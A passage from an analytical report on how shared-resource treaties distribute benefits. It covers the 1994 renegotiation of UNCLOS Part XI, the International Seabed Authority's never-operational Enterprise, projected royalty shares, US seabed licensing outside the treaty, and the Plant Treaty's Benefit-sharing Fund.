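| Compensation for land-based producers | Softened to assistance from surplus mining payments and donations |
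| Fixed payment rates | Deleted, with rates to be set later |
| Review conference | Deleted, though the Assembly may review the system if the Council recommends it |

Under the 1994 payment terms, developing countries kept their claim to a share but lost the guaranteed rates that would have set its value. The Authority must now keep its rates within the range that miners pay on land for similar minerals. Miners owe the annual fee only once commercial production begins, and an application for either exploration or mining carries a $250,000 fee. If the Authority later changes the payment system, a company with an existing contract can keep its old terms.

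The Agreement also changed who could block a decision. It divides the 36-member Council into chambers: four major consumers of the metals, four of the largest investors in seabed mining, four major exporters, and the developing countries that hold the other seats. A substantive decision needs a two-thirds majority of the Council and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it, so three investor states can block it.

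The rule favours approval of mining applications. Once the Authority's technical commission has recommended a plan, the Council can reject it only with two-thirds of the votes overall and a majority in every chamber. If all four investor states vote, two of them can block a rejection. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally takes effect after 60 days.

The United States, which had the largest economy when the Convention entered into force, can claim a seat among the consumers whenever it joins. The five largest contributors to the budget also sit on a new Finance Committee for as long as the Authority depends on members' contributions. The committee decides matters of substance by consensus, and the Authority must consider its recommendations before adopting rules for sharing mining revenue. Changes to Part XI now need consensus in the Council, so a single Council member can block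 them. These arrangements bore out the prediction Pardo had made about voting power some 27 years earlier.

Other clauses made joining easier. The Authority would start small and grow only as mining required. Companies that had already spent at least $30 million on seabed research could qualify for exploration contracts without proving their finances and technical skill again. Their terms would be as good as those for investors registered under the Convention. This gave the American-led consortia a way into the system they had avoided.

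### Who joined afterwards

Germany and Australia joined the Convention in 1994, Italy in 1995, France, Japan and China in 1996, and Russia and Britain in 1997. The Agreement entered into force in July 1996. Any state that ratified the Convention after July 1994 automatically accepted the new terms. By 2025, membership had reached 169 states and the European Union, according to the International Seabed Authority.

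The United States signed the Agreement in 1994 and became a provisional member of the Authority. Provisional membership ended for everyone in November 1998, and the Senate has never approved the treaty. The 1980 mining law remained in force, and the United States has used it since 2025 to pursue its own seabed licensing.

American opponents thought the renegotiation had not gone far enough. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement did not resolve serious problems with UNCLOS*, an undated collection of their arguments, objects that the Authority can still send mining revenue to developing countries and that the duty to cooperate could become a duty to hand over technology. It also warns that production limits could return, because the Convention still aims to protect developing countries from falling metal prices. This last fear seems exaggerated, since the 1994 text deleted the production ceiling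 and three of the four consumer states could block a new one. The objection to sharing revenue is harder to answer, because any version of the bargain would involve sharing some.

The United States also had less to lose by staying out than the other industrialized countries, because it already had much of what the rest of the Convention offered. In March 1983 Reagan proclaimed an exclusive economic zone of 200 nautical miles and announced that the United States would follow the Convention's navigation rules, which it regarded as existing international law. Tommy Koh of Singapore, the president of the conference, had objected three months earlier that states could not take the parts they liked and disregard the others. But other countries had little means of withholding those parts, since denying American ships passage would have meant confronting the US Navy.

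### What the membership figures can prove

The Convention covered far more than mining. It allowed coastal states a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles and control of fish, oil and gas out to 200. It guaranteed ships and aircraft passage through international straits, and set rules for marine research, pollution and the settlement of disputes. Its preamble says that the problems of the oceans "need to be considered as a whole", and states could not reject Part XI and ratify the rest. The negotiators had designed the Convention as a package so that a country could accept a loss on one subject in return for a gain on another.

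A ratification therefore cannot show what a state thought of its mining share. Fiji was the first country to ratify, and the Bahamas and Indonesia were also among the first 60. All three are archipelagos, and the Convention let them draw their boundaries around their outermost islands and treat the waters inside as their own. This gave them good reason to join, regardless of seabed mining.

Landlocked countries are a better test, because they could not gain a fishing zone or a continental shelf. Zambia, Mali, Paraguay, Botswana, Uganda and Zimbabwe were among the first 60 countries to ratify. But Zambia mined copper and cobalt, and Botswana and Zimbabwe mined nickel, so the production ceiling gave these three a separate reason to support Part XI. The Convention also gave landlocked countries rights of access to the sea. At most, the six ratifications suggest that a share in the seabed appealed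 to countries that had no seabed mining to restrain.

The 1994 change is more informative because it altered the mining terms and left the rest of the Convention almost unchanged. Britain and Germany could have had the same navigation rights and economic zones in 1982, but they joined only after Part XI changed, so the old mining terms had probably kept them out. The Convention's entry into force may also have contributed, since it created a tribunal and other bodies in which members would want representation.

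However, the industrialized countries joined after the treaty required less of them and their companies, which lowered F in the joining condition. This evidence therefore concerns the burden rather than the attraction of the share. Developing countries continued to join after their prospective share lost value, with India ratifying in 1995 and South Africa in 1997. None of the 60 original members withdrew, although the Convention lets a state leave on a year's notice. If the mining share had been their main reason for belonging, we might expect some of them to have left.

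The package also weakened any threat by developing countries to leave during the renegotiation. A country that left in protest over Part XI would have risked its treaty rights to its fishing zone and its access to the Convention's courts. The industrialized countries were still outside the Convention and could wait for better terms.

### Rescue or retreat

The General Assembly presented the 1994 Agreement as a way to achieve universal participation, and by that measure it largely succeeded. Nandan and colleagues take a similar view. Nandan had an interest in defending the text because he chaired the group that drafted it, but the financial argument is sound. Without the industrialized countries, the Authority would have had few members able to fund it and little control over the companies most likely to mine. A guaranteed royalty was worth little if those companies planned to mine under American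 or German licences.

Others regard the same changes as a betrayal. The Policy Center for the New South's *The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea at Forty* (2024) argues that Part XI abandoned its promises and became a "convention for the rich". It also argues that signatories broke their duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose before ratifying it. That charge is weak, since the United States, Britain and Germany had not signed, and many of the countries that had already ratified voted for the changes. Malta and Tanzania co-sponsored the 1994 resolution, though Tanzania had proposed in 1971 that the Authority control all seabed mining.

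Egede and Charles give the more measured verdict that common heritage survived as a principle but that the changes weakened it in practice. The history of the bargain supports them. In 1976 Kissinger offered financing and technology in return for private access to the seabed, and developing countries gave up their demand for an international monopoly to obtain them. The 1994 Agreement removed the duty to finance the Enterprise and the compulsory transfer of technology, but it let private companies keep their access and did not establish the monopoly that developing countries had originally demanded.

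The developing countries lost more in bargaining position than in money. No company had begun commercial mining by 1994, so the industrialized countries had not yet earned anything from the access they kept. The developing countries had given up a large claim on revenue, which the main mining states refused to recognize, in exchange for a vaguer claim that most of those states accepted.

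## The Enterprise: the international mining company that never mined

The Enterprise was supposed to bring developing countries into seabed mining as owners. All members would own it jointly through the Authority, and it would mine nodules, refine them and sell the metal alongside private companies and state agencies. As of 2026, it has a staff of two and has never applied to explore or mine a site.

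The idea is older than Kissinger's 1976 offers. The International Seabed Authority's *Legislative History of the “Enterprise” under the United Nations Convention* (2002) traces the name to a working paper that thirteen Latin American and Caribbean countries submitted in 1971. In 1969, Kuwait had suggested an international body that would mine mostly in partnership with private or government companies. A report by the UN Secretary-General that year warned that any such body would need a lot of starting capital, perhaps around $100 million, and would have problems with patents and trade secrets.

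The 1982 Convention gave the Enterprise a 15-member governing board, which the Authority's Assembly would elect, and let it run its own operations within the Council's directives. Egede, Pal and Charles (2019), in *A Study on Issues Related to the Operationalization of the Enterprise*, compare it to a state-owned mining corporation at the international level. They add that it could also transport, process and sell minerals that other miners had recovered, because the negotiators rejected a proposal to limit it to minerals it had mined itself.

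### One site to keep and one to hand over

The Convention adopted Kissinger's two-site proposal as part of the parallel system, which lets both the Enterprise and outside contractors mine. A company applying for a nodule contract must divide its area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and give the Authority its survey data on both. The Authority then chooses one part to reserve.

Suppose the whole area is worth $160 million. If the company divides it evenly, it keeps $80 million whichever part the Authority takes. If it divides the area into parts worth $100 million and $60 million, the Authority can take the better one and leave the company with $60 million. An uneven division helps the company only if it knows something about the seabed that is not in the data it gives the Authority.

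This part of the bargain produced results. The International Seabed Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2024) lists 839,218 square kilometres of nodule sites still available in the bank of reserved areas, an area larger than Turkey. The bank had only 3,000 square kilometres for cobalt-rich crusts, another type of deposit. Later rules for crusts and for metal sulphides let applicants offer the Enterprise a stake in a future joint venture instead of a site, and eleven contractors chose the stake.

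The Authority obtained the sites because it could refuse a contract to any company that did not give up a site, but it had no similar power over the governments that were supposed to pay for a mine.

### Loans, guarantees and machinery

The Enterprise needed money and equipment to mine its site, so the 1982 text obliged member states to finance its first mine, from exploration to selling the metal. They would provide half the money as long-term, interest-free loans and guarantee the Enterprise's borrowing for the other half, with each state contributing in proportion to its share of the UN budget. For a $1 billion mine, a country that paid 25% of that budget, as the United States then did, would have lent $125 million and guaranteed another $125 million. If the Enterprise could not get equipment otherwise, it could use the compulsory technology clause.

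The 1994 renegotiation removed both forms of support and delayed the company's independence. The Authority's secretariat performs the Enterprise's functions until the Council directs the Enterprise to operate separately, and the Enterprise's first mining operations must be joint ventures. The Council has to consider independence only if someone applies for a joint venture with the Enterprise, or if the Authority approves another miner's plan for commercial extraction. In the case of a joint venture, the Council must also find that the venture accords with "sound commercial principles", which neither treaty defines.

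Under these rules, the Enterprise can accept voluntary contributions from governments, but its only likely source of steady income is its own operations. It can't begin those without a partner, and until it has one it must rely on the secretariat to negotiate. If the Authority approved another operator's mine, the Council would at least have to discuss the Enterprise's independence, but the Authority has not yet adopted the rules it needs to approve one.

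### Attempts to start it

Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian company, became the first serious partner to come forward in October 2012. It wanted to develop eight reserved blocks in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the nodule field between Hawaii and Mexico. The blocks had come from Belgian, British, Russian and Chinese contractors. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Proposal for a joint venture operation with the Enterprise* (2013), Nautilus offered to spend about $550,000 over three years on a resource estimate, a financial model and a full business plan, and also to pay the Authority $100,000 a year. The Council would consider the plan in 2015, and the partners would sign a binding agreement in 2016.

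Because the original contractors had first refusal, Nautilus could do the preparatory work and then lose a site to the company that had surveyed it. Under its draft, a contractor that used this right would therefore have to repay Nautilus three times what Nautilus had spent.

The Enterprise had almost nobody to negotiate for it. Its interim head, the International Seabed Authority's principal legal officer, retired at the end of February 2013, and by March the Authority had not named a successor. In the Authority's *Considerations relating to a proposal by Nautilus Minerals Inc* (2013), the Secretary-General advised against letting the secretariat negotiate, because it was too small to prepare a credible business plan and also had duties towards Nautilus and rival contractors. The alternatives were to build a separate unit or hire an outside representative. The Secretary-General recommended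 that neither should cost member states anything, and asked the Council to consider whether Nautilus's annual fee would be enough to pay for it.

In July 2013, the Council agreed by consensus that it was "premature for the Enterprise to function independently". The International Seabed Authority reported that the Council also asked for a study of the legal, technical and financial questions, and decided that the Nautilus proposal should no longer delay other applications for the same reserved areas. Nautilus went into liquidation in 2019, so accepting its proposal might not have produced a mine either.

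Egede, Pal and Charles completed the study in June 2019, nearly six years after the Council requested it. They recommended building up the Enterprise in four steps, adding staff and money only as its work required.

Poland had meanwhile proposed a joint venture of its own. In August 2018, the Authority hired Eden Charles, a former ambassador of Trinidad and Tobago to the UN and one of the study's authors, as a special representative to examine the proposal. The Council's discussion of it raised questions about benefit sharing, transparency, liability and environmental protection, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental talks. The proposal did not lead to a joint venture.

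The Council created a dedicated post of interim director general in March 2023, and Charles took it up in January 2024. The International Seabed Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2025) describes meetings with eight states that sponsor contractors, followed by letters to contractors and sponsors in general. Many replied that a joint venture might be possible later, but some worried about the lack of mining rules.

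By May 2026 the Enterprise consisted of Charles and one research assistant. In the International Seabed Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2026), Charles describes "very encouraging discussions" with an unnamed entity about mining, processing and marketing. The partner would provide the capital and technology, and the Enterprise would contribute reserved areas.

The Council discussed that report in July. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), France thought some of the preparations were premature, while the African Group wanted a clear roadmap for building the Enterprise's capacity. Russia and India pointed out that nobody had defined "sound commercial principles", 32 years after the phrase entered the 1994 Agreement. The Council took note of the report without directing the Enterprise to begin independent work.

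### How private companies reached the reserved areas

Reserved areas are open to developing countries as well as to the Enterprise. A developing country can apply directly or sponsor a company, which means vouching for the company and accepting legal responsibility for supervising it. The Enterprise has priority, but it must decide within six months whether it intends to work the site, or within a further year if it reports that it is discussing a joint venture. With no money or equipment, the Enterprise can hardly use that priority.

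Nauru and Tonga were the first to use this route. Nauru Ocean Resources obtained its exploration contract in 2011 and Tonga Offshore Mining in early 2012. JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* identifies both as subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that is now in dispute with the Authority over their contracts. Kiribati, Singapore and the Cook Islands later sponsored applicants too.

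According to The Metals Company's disclosures to investors, the first two sponsors, Nauru and Tonga, would each get a payment, based on the nodules recovered, once production passed a minimum level. Nauru would also get a yearly administration fee, and Tonga would recover the direct costs of its supervision. Most of the benefit therefore depends on mining that has not begun.

Sponsors have little bargaining power to ask for more. A company needs only one willing government, and more than a hundred developing countries are eligible, so a government that demands a high price can lose the business to another. The Enterprise would have had more bargaining power as a single owner negotiating over many sites on behalf of every member.

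Nauru defended the arrangement in 2010, when it asked the Authority to seek a legal opinion on how much liability a sponsor takes on. It argued that many developing countries lacked the money and expertise to mine the deep seabed, and could take part only by working with private companies. In 2011 judges at the Law of the Sea tribunal advised that a sponsor that has adopted and enforced suitable laws is not liable for damage its contractor causes. This made sponsorship affordable for a country that could never pay to clean up an accident.

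The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, has also defended the system. In September 2025, Bahrain sponsored an application for six reserved blocks by a subsidiary of the American company Impossible Metals. In the company's press release, Carvalho welcomed the first application from an Arab country as a sign of the system's "universality, legitimacy and functionality".

Critics question whether developing countries are really taking part. The rules require a sponsored company to be under the effective control of its sponsor or of another developing country, yet a foreign parent can own it and supply its money and technology. In practice, the Authority has accepted registration in the sponsoring country and supervision under its laws, but effective control was still under discussion in July 2026. The Netherlands wanted a standard for it before the Council considers any application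 to mine. At the same meeting, the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, an alliance of environmental groups, urged the Council to reject the Bahrain application. Greenpeace complained that The Metals Company had used data gathered under Nauru's contract to support its applications to the US government, which is outside the treaty.

Nauru's argument is a strong account of what small states could realistically do once the Enterprise had lost its funding, but it is weaker support for the claim that sponsorship fulfils the original promise. The Authority reserved the site for developing countries. Nauru may earn something from it, but the others would receive no more than their general share of royalties.

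### Why it never became a mining company

No one has mined the Area commercially, not even contractors with plenty of money and equipment. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026) reports that many contractors have spent much less on exploration than they planned and blame the lack of mining rules. Even a well-funded Enterprise would probably not be producing metal today. If members had built its first mine in the 1980s or 1990s, when metal prices were often weak, they might well have lost the money they lent.

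The strongest explanation for why the Enterprise did not even become a working company is lack of capital. Nautilus offered to pay for most of the preparatory work, but the Authority still had no negotiator and no agreed way to pay for one. A modest budget for lawyers and analysts would have let it examine the offer properly, even if it still could not have opened a mine.

Lack of technology seems to have mattered less. A joint-venture partner would bring its own equipment, and two companies developing mining systems approached the Enterprise.

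Opposition from competing states is easy to document before 1994, but the evidence for active obstruction after that is much weaker. The Council made its 2013 decision by consensus, so its developing members accepted it too. By then some developing countries were also competitors, since Singapore and Fiji had each sponsored a company that wanted one of the blocks in the Nautilus proposal. No government appears to have provided the money that would have kept the project going.

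The lack of revenue made it harder for the Enterprise to find partners, but sponsorship gave potential partners a more specific reason to look elsewhere. Nautilus owned Tonga Offshore Mining in 2012, so it already held a reserved site through Tonga when it approached the Enterprise. Impossible Metals expressed interest in a joint venture with the Enterprise in January 2025, then applied through Bahrain that September. The day after that application, Charles told the Secretary-General that the Enterprise had no objection.

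## Seabed revenue that has not arrived and mining licences outside the treaty

By late 2026, no state had received a share of revenue from mining the Area, because nobody had mined it commercially or paid a royalty. Members still contribute every year to the Authority's running costs. Governments are still negotiating what miners should pay and how to divide the money. The United States is considering applications from companies that want to mine the Area without paying the Authority anything.

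### How the money would reach states

The 1994 Agreement deleted the fixed payment rates, so members have to agree on new ones. Under the leading model, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed for the Authority, a contractor would pay 2% of the value of the metals it recovers for the first five years of production and 6% after that. The later rate is half the top rate in the 1982 text. Negotiators have also considered rates that rise with metal prices, and royalties combined with a share of profits.

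According to Bombaka and Tippet's *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, the Authority's Finance Committee has proposed that royalties first cover running costs, then fund the Enterprise and assistance to developing countries whose mines on land lose income to seabed metals. States would share what was left, with no guaranteed minimum. Greenpeace, which opposes seabed mining, commissioned the analysis.

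The proposed formulas for dividing the remainder start from population and income. If two countries have equal populations but one has twice the income per head, a formula that divides population by income would give the poorer country two-thirds of their combined share. The economist Dale Squires, who reported to the committee in 2025, proposed weights that also account for a country's vulnerability to outside shocks, but these change the results only slightly. Brazil would still get more than Nigeria, which has more people and a much lower income.

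The alternative is a Common Heritage Fund, which would pay for research, training and technical help for developing countries. Pooling the money makes sense if each country's payment would be too small to matter. But Bombaka and Tippet object that the fund would become the main benefit by default, even though no one has shown that it could deliver much. A country's share would also be harder to value in advance, because a management board would decide where the money went.

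### What each country might receive

Bombaka and Tippet assume that three nodule mines open in 2028 and three more in 2031. They apply the MIT royalty and Squires's formula, and give all amounts in 2018 dollars.

| Country | Yearly share, 2028–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | $2.3 million | $12.2 million | $23.6 million |
| Nigeria | $1.9 million | $9.9 million | $19.2 million |
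| Zambia | $281,000 | $1.5 million | $2.8 million |
| Fiji | $68,000 | $354,000 | $687,000 |
| Nauru | $20,000 | $105,000 | $203,000 |
| Tuvalu | $5,000 | $27,000 | $52,000 |

Zambia's estimated share for the last period is about $2.8 million a year, or 0.014% of its GDP. The estimate assumes that six mines at full capacity sell metals worth $16.05 billion a year, so a 6% royalty yields $963 million. Subtracting $13 million for the Authority's running costs and about $241 million, a quarter of the royalties, for assistance to land-based producers leaves $709 million, of which Zambia receives 0.4%.

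Zambia ratified the Convention in 1983. At the 5% discount rate used in the opening example, even a guaranteed payment of $2.8 million in 2036 would have been worth about $210,000 to Zambia when it ratified.

These estimates are probably too high in some respects. Nobody has applied to the Authority for a mining contract, so three mines in 2028 look very unlikely. The calculation also subtracts nothing for the Enterprise or for repaying members' past contributions, although both may come out of the royalties. A higher royalty would raise the figures, but not enough to change the conclusion. At the 12% rate of the 1982 text, Zambia would still receive less than $6 million a year.

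Zambia might get more from the assistance money, because it mines copper and cobalt and relatively few countries would qualify. A tenth of that money would be $24 million a year. But the payment would compensate Zambia for lost export income, so the country might be no better off than if nobody had mined the seabed.

Bombaka and Tippet also stress that mining companies would keep 94% to 98% of the revenue. This figure is less informative than it seems, because the companies would have to pay for ships, machinery and refining from their share, and nobody outside the companies has reliable figures for those costs.

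### Why the mining rules remain unfinished

The Authority has been working on a mining code since 2000. It has adopted rules for exploring all three types of deposit, but none for commercial mining. In June 2021 Nauru announced that a company it sponsored intended to apply for a mining contract. Under the 1994 Agreement, this gave the Council two years to finish the rules, and it missed the deadline. Some lawyers think the Council would now have to consider an application without the rules, but most member states reject that view.

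Delegates from around 85 countries resumed the talks in July 2026. They made progress on test mining, regional environmental plans and provisions against monopolies, according to IISD's *Complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules*. But Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 16 July 2026* (2026) records that liability and the payment system were still under negotiation on 16 July. The Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) reports that the code remained unfinished and negotiations would continue into 2027.

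The Convention requires the Council to adopt such rules by consensus, so any of its 36 members can hold them up. Members disagree about how much environmental damage to allow and how to measure it, and scientists know little about much of the deep seabed. Some governments do not want mining to begin at all, so they have little reason to compromise on a code that would permit it. They can defend waiting by pointing to unresolved technical questions.

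### The American route around the Authority

The United States still regulates seabed mining in international waters under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which Congress meant to apply only until a treaty regulated such mining. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the Act, issued four exploration licences for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone in 1984, according to CSIS's *Between rocks and a hard place*, and two survive.

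The Act became important again on 24 April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14285. The order directed federal agencies to facilitate seabed mining under American law, including in areas beyond national jurisdiction. Within days, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company applied for two exploration licences and a commercial recovery permit, which would let it mine and sell nodules. It submitted an amended application in July.

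NOAA then adopted a rule that lets companies seek a licence and a permit together. The Metals Company combined its requests for one site, USA-A. Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA Consolidated Application for Nodule Recovery* (2026) reports that NOAA found this application fully compliant on 28 April 2026, which allowed its review to continue. The agency scheduled a public hearing for 13 October.

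The company wants only an exploration licence for its second site, USA-B. On 26 May, NOAA certified that the company was eligible for one. NOAA must still complete a final environmental impact statement before issuing the licence, according to its letter in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Permit Applications and Consultation Requests* (2026). Two conservation groups sued over the certification in September. One of them, the Center for Biological Diversity, alleges in its press release *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) that NOAA withheld documents the public needed to judge the application.

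On 9 November, The Metals Company said it expected NOAA to decide on a licence and recovery permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). By early December, there were no reports that NOAA had issued either. The agency's only known licences for the Area are therefore the four from 1984, and it has issued no permit for commercial recovery.

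Mathlouthi (2026), in an article on pollution law, overstates what has happened so far by writing that the United States "has begun to license commercial recovery" in the zone. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) describes leases for which a company bid $6 million, but these cover 31.5 million acres of federal waters, which lie outside the Area.

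Even so, at least three other companies want exploration licences. *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026), a Mongabay analysis in The Maritime Executive, found that American licences and applications in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone cover about half as much seabed as the international community has designated for mining there. Some overlap with sites the Authority has already contracted out, and others overlap with its reserved areas.

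### The inquiry and the two lawsuits

The Metals Company also holds exploration contracts from the Authority through Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML). The group can fall back on these contracts if the American route fails. They also give the Authority leverage, because it can decline to renew them.

In 2025 the Council asked its Legal and Technical Commission to investigate whether contractors had broken their obligations. It told the commission to follow due process and to let the contractors and their sponsoring states respond. The Council extended the inquiry in 2026, and Mondaq's *Deep sea mining in 2026* reported that it expected a full report in July. NORI's contract was due for renewal at that month's session.

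NORI and TOML sued the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the part of the Law of the Sea tribunal that handles disputes over the Area. These are the chamber's first contentious cases. On 18 July 2026, the chamber issued orders on provisional measures, which govern the parties' conduct until the judges decide the main dispute. The orders do not settle whether either company broke its contract. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) argues that they are the first judicial guidance on how the Authority may use its discretion in the meantime, and that they treat fair procedure as part of effective regulation.

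At its meeting that month, the Council extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The contract was apparently NORI's. If so, the group could keep seeking American permission without yet losing its place in the treaty system. Due process protects companies from arbitrary treatment, but it also makes expulsion slower and less certain.

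### What an outsider gains, and whether it may

A company mining under an American permit would keep the metals and owe the Authority no royalty. The American law had its own small levy, but Congress repealed it in 1997. In Bombaka and Tippet's scenario, an average mine at full capacity sells about $2.7 billion of metals a year, so the 6% royalty would be about $160 million. Zambia would lose roughly $480,000 a year for each such mine that operated outside the treaty instead of under it.

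The first outsider would also gain because, while the Authority's members hold back, none of their contractors can compete with it by selling nodules from the Area. But the company might have trouble proving that it owns the nodules it sells. Clifford Chance's *The race to mine the seabed* (2026) warns investors about litigation and about the Authority's position that American permits may infringe its powers.

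The Convention forbids anyone to acquire minerals from the Area except under its rules, and bars members from recognising claims made any other way. The United States replies that it never joined, and its 1980 Act treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas. Opponents of this position argue that the common heritage principle has become customary international law, which can bind a state that has not joined the Convention. They can cite the United States' vote for the General Assembly's 1970 declaration of that principle. But the United States has maintained for decades that its companies may mine, and a state that persistently objects while a custom is forming may not be bound by it.

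The American case seems strongest on payment, because a royalty would be hard to derive from customary law when the Authority's own members haven't agreed on one. The case is weaker where the companies have ties to member states. Nauru, Tonga and Canada (where The Metals Company is based) have all ratified the Convention, and an American permit does not release them from their obligations under it.

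Mathlouthi separates the Convention's environmental duties from its bargain over minerals. Mathlouthi argues that a non-party must still prevent pollution, exercise due diligence and assess the environmental impact before mining, because those duties are customary law. The evidence includes American practice and the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, to which the United States is a party. The duties also matter in practice because mining stirs up plumes of sediment that drift beyond the licensed site, so the harm may reach areas the United States does not claim to license.

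Mathlouthi concludes that leaving the treaty system concentrates responsibility on the state that issues the permit, and suggests that the Council ask the chamber for an advisory opinion. The argument could make careless mining more costly for the United States, but it would bring no money to the states promised a share, because obligations on pollution do not include a royalty.

### Members that would give up the revenue

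Several members criticised The Metals Company's American applications at the Authority's meetings in July 2025. President Surangel Whipps Jr. of Palau said there that promises about seabed mining "have proven false" (Inside Climate News, *Nations Denounce Deep Sea Mining Company's Bid to Exploit Metals*). He also objected to writing the mining rules to "artificial deadlines" (allAfrica, 2025). The meetings ended without a moratorium.

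By then, more than 35 governments supported a moratorium, a pause or a ban. MiningMX's *Deep-sea mining sparks fierce global debate ahead of COP31* (2026) reports that in November 2026 France, Tuvalu, Panama and others were pushing for a ban ahead of the COP31 climate summit. Stopping seabed mining also has some support in Washington. Keating-Bitonti (2026), of the Congressional Research Service, describes one bill that would stop NOAA from issuing licences and permits, and another that would have American representatives call for a moratorium until the Authority adopts effective environmental rules.

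Moratorium supporters mainly cite environmental harm and scientific uncertainty, and the prospective revenue gives many of them little reason to change their minds. Even in the most productive period of Bombaka and Tippet's scenario, Tuvalu would give up about $52,000 a year and Palau about $297,000. The Marshall Islands could expect $11,000 a year at first, while it has earned about $31 million a year from selling access to its tuna. If mining plumes threatened even a small part of that fishery, the royalty would not cover the loss.

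Nauru's general share would also be tiny, at about $203,000 a year in the last period. But Nauru expects separate payments from The Metals Company for sponsoring NORI, so it has a much larger stake in mining than the division formula gives it. Neighbours without such contracts would face many of the same environmental risks but receive only the general share.

A moratorium adopted by the Authority would bind its contractors but would not cancel an American permit. Members would forgo royalties while companies licensed by the United States could still mine.

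## Crop seeds: a shared pool that users rarely paid for

In 2001, governments agreed to share some of the proceeds from seed sales under the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture (ITPGRFA), or Plant Treaty. Seed companies already had products to sell, so the proceeds did not depend on a new industry emerging. Genetic resources are plant, animal or microbial material whose genes give it actual or potential value. No country has all the crop diversity its farmers need. A breeder whose wheat is dying of a new fungus, for example, may find resistance in an old variety from another continent.

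The treaty took seven years to negotiate and entered into force in June 2004. By November 2025 it had 155 members (Tsioumani, Muzurakis and colleagues, 2025, *Summary of the Eleventh Session of the Governing Body*).

### How the pool works

Members put seeds and other samples of listed crops into a common pool and let one another's breeders use them. The list covers 35 crops and 29 forage plants, which negotiators chose because they are important to food security and countries depend on one another for them. Wheat, rice, maize and potatoes are on it, but soybeans and coffee are not. Switzer, Morgera and colleagues (2023) explain in *Compilation of lessons learned from other international funding mechanisms* that the only samples a member has to include are those that its government controls and that are in the public domain. Private companies may choose to add their own collections.

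To get a sample, a breeder signs a standard contract that members adopted in 2006. The breeder must pay only if it sells a product that contains pool material and that others may not freely use for research and breeding, usually because of a patent. It then owes 0.77% of that product's sales. The breeder can instead choose to pay 0.5% of its sales of every variety of the crop for ten years, whether or not those varieties contain pool material.

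Suppose a company sells $100 million of maize seed a year, including $10 million from a patented variety bred from a pool sample. It would owe $77,000 a year if it paid on the product, or $500,000 if it paid on the whole crop. Paying on the whole crop becomes cheaper only when patented varieties bred from the pool bring in more than about 65% of its maize sales. If the company left the variety open to other breeders and had not chosen to pay on the whole crop, it would owe nothing, though the contract would encourage it to pay voluntarily.

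The money goes into the treaty's Benefit-sharing Fund, which awards grants to competing projects. The grants are meant mainly to help farmers who conserve and use crop diversity, especially those in developing countries. A country that supplies thousands of samples has no claim to a matching share, so it cannot work out in advance what the promise is worth to it.

### What users paid

The fund received its first payment from users (those who profit from the resource) in mid-2018, twelve years after members adopted the contract. Even that payment concerned a crop that was not on the treaty's list, and Switzer and colleagues report that experts attribute it to national legislation. By 2022 users had paid $391,721 in total, or 1.26% of the fund's money.

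A paper for the treaty's working group on reform, the ITPGRFA Secretariat's *Benefit-sharing Fund* (2025), lists everything the fund had received by 16 May 2025:

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the pool | $824,680 | 2.2% |
| Governments and the European Commission | $33.1 million | 90% |
| Donations from seed industry associations | $1.4 million | 3.8% |
| International Fund for Agricultural Development | $1.5 million | 4.1% |
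| Other | $7,952 | Under 0.1% |

User payments more than doubled between 2022 and 2025 but came from only six users. One of them, the Dutch vegetable seed company Nunhems, supplied 89% of that money. SEMAE, a French seed industry body, donated more than all six users combined paid. Norway and Italy together provided 59% of the fund.

Kent Nnadozie, the treaty's Secretary, counts nearly 7 million samples exchanged through the pool since 2007 under more than 110,000 contracts. User payments work out to about 12 cents per sample.

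Norway tried a different way of linking contributions to seed sales. Each year its government gives the fund 0.1% of the value of all seed sold in the country, whether or not the seed is connected to the pool. The money comes from the state, so the Secretariat counts it as a government donation. Norway estimated that if every developed country did the same, the fund would receive about $200 million over ten years. But *Estimating Income to Be Expected from Possible Changes* (Moeller and Stannard, 2014) found that no other country had followed. Norway had contributed $648,178 this way since 2009, and its payments were the fund's only predictable source of income at the time.

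### Forecasts and receipts

In March 2013 an advisory committee noted that use of the pool had brought the fund nothing "despite earlier expectations" (Srinivasan, 2014, *Innovative Approaches For Enhancing The Flow Of Funds*). Moeller and Stannard estimated that patented varieties of the listed crops could generate $6.07 million a year at the existing rate, of which the fund might collect $4.85 million. A second model, which projected use of the pool to 2038, gave a maximum of $35.64 million a year.

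Between the first payment in 2018 and May 2025, users paid roughly $120,000 a year, about a fortieth of the estimated $4.85 million. The estimate was optimistic because it assumed that companies would pay 80% of what they owed on patented varieties and did not account for companies that avoided the pool. Moeller and Stannard warned about that omission and about the poor data for identifying varieties that contained pool material.

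### How sellers avoid owing anything

The shortfall exists partly because turning a sample into a commercial variety takes years, and most crosses fail. In 2014, products that might contain pool material were only starting to reach the market. This explanation was reasonable then but is less convincing now that breeders have used the contract for almost two decades.

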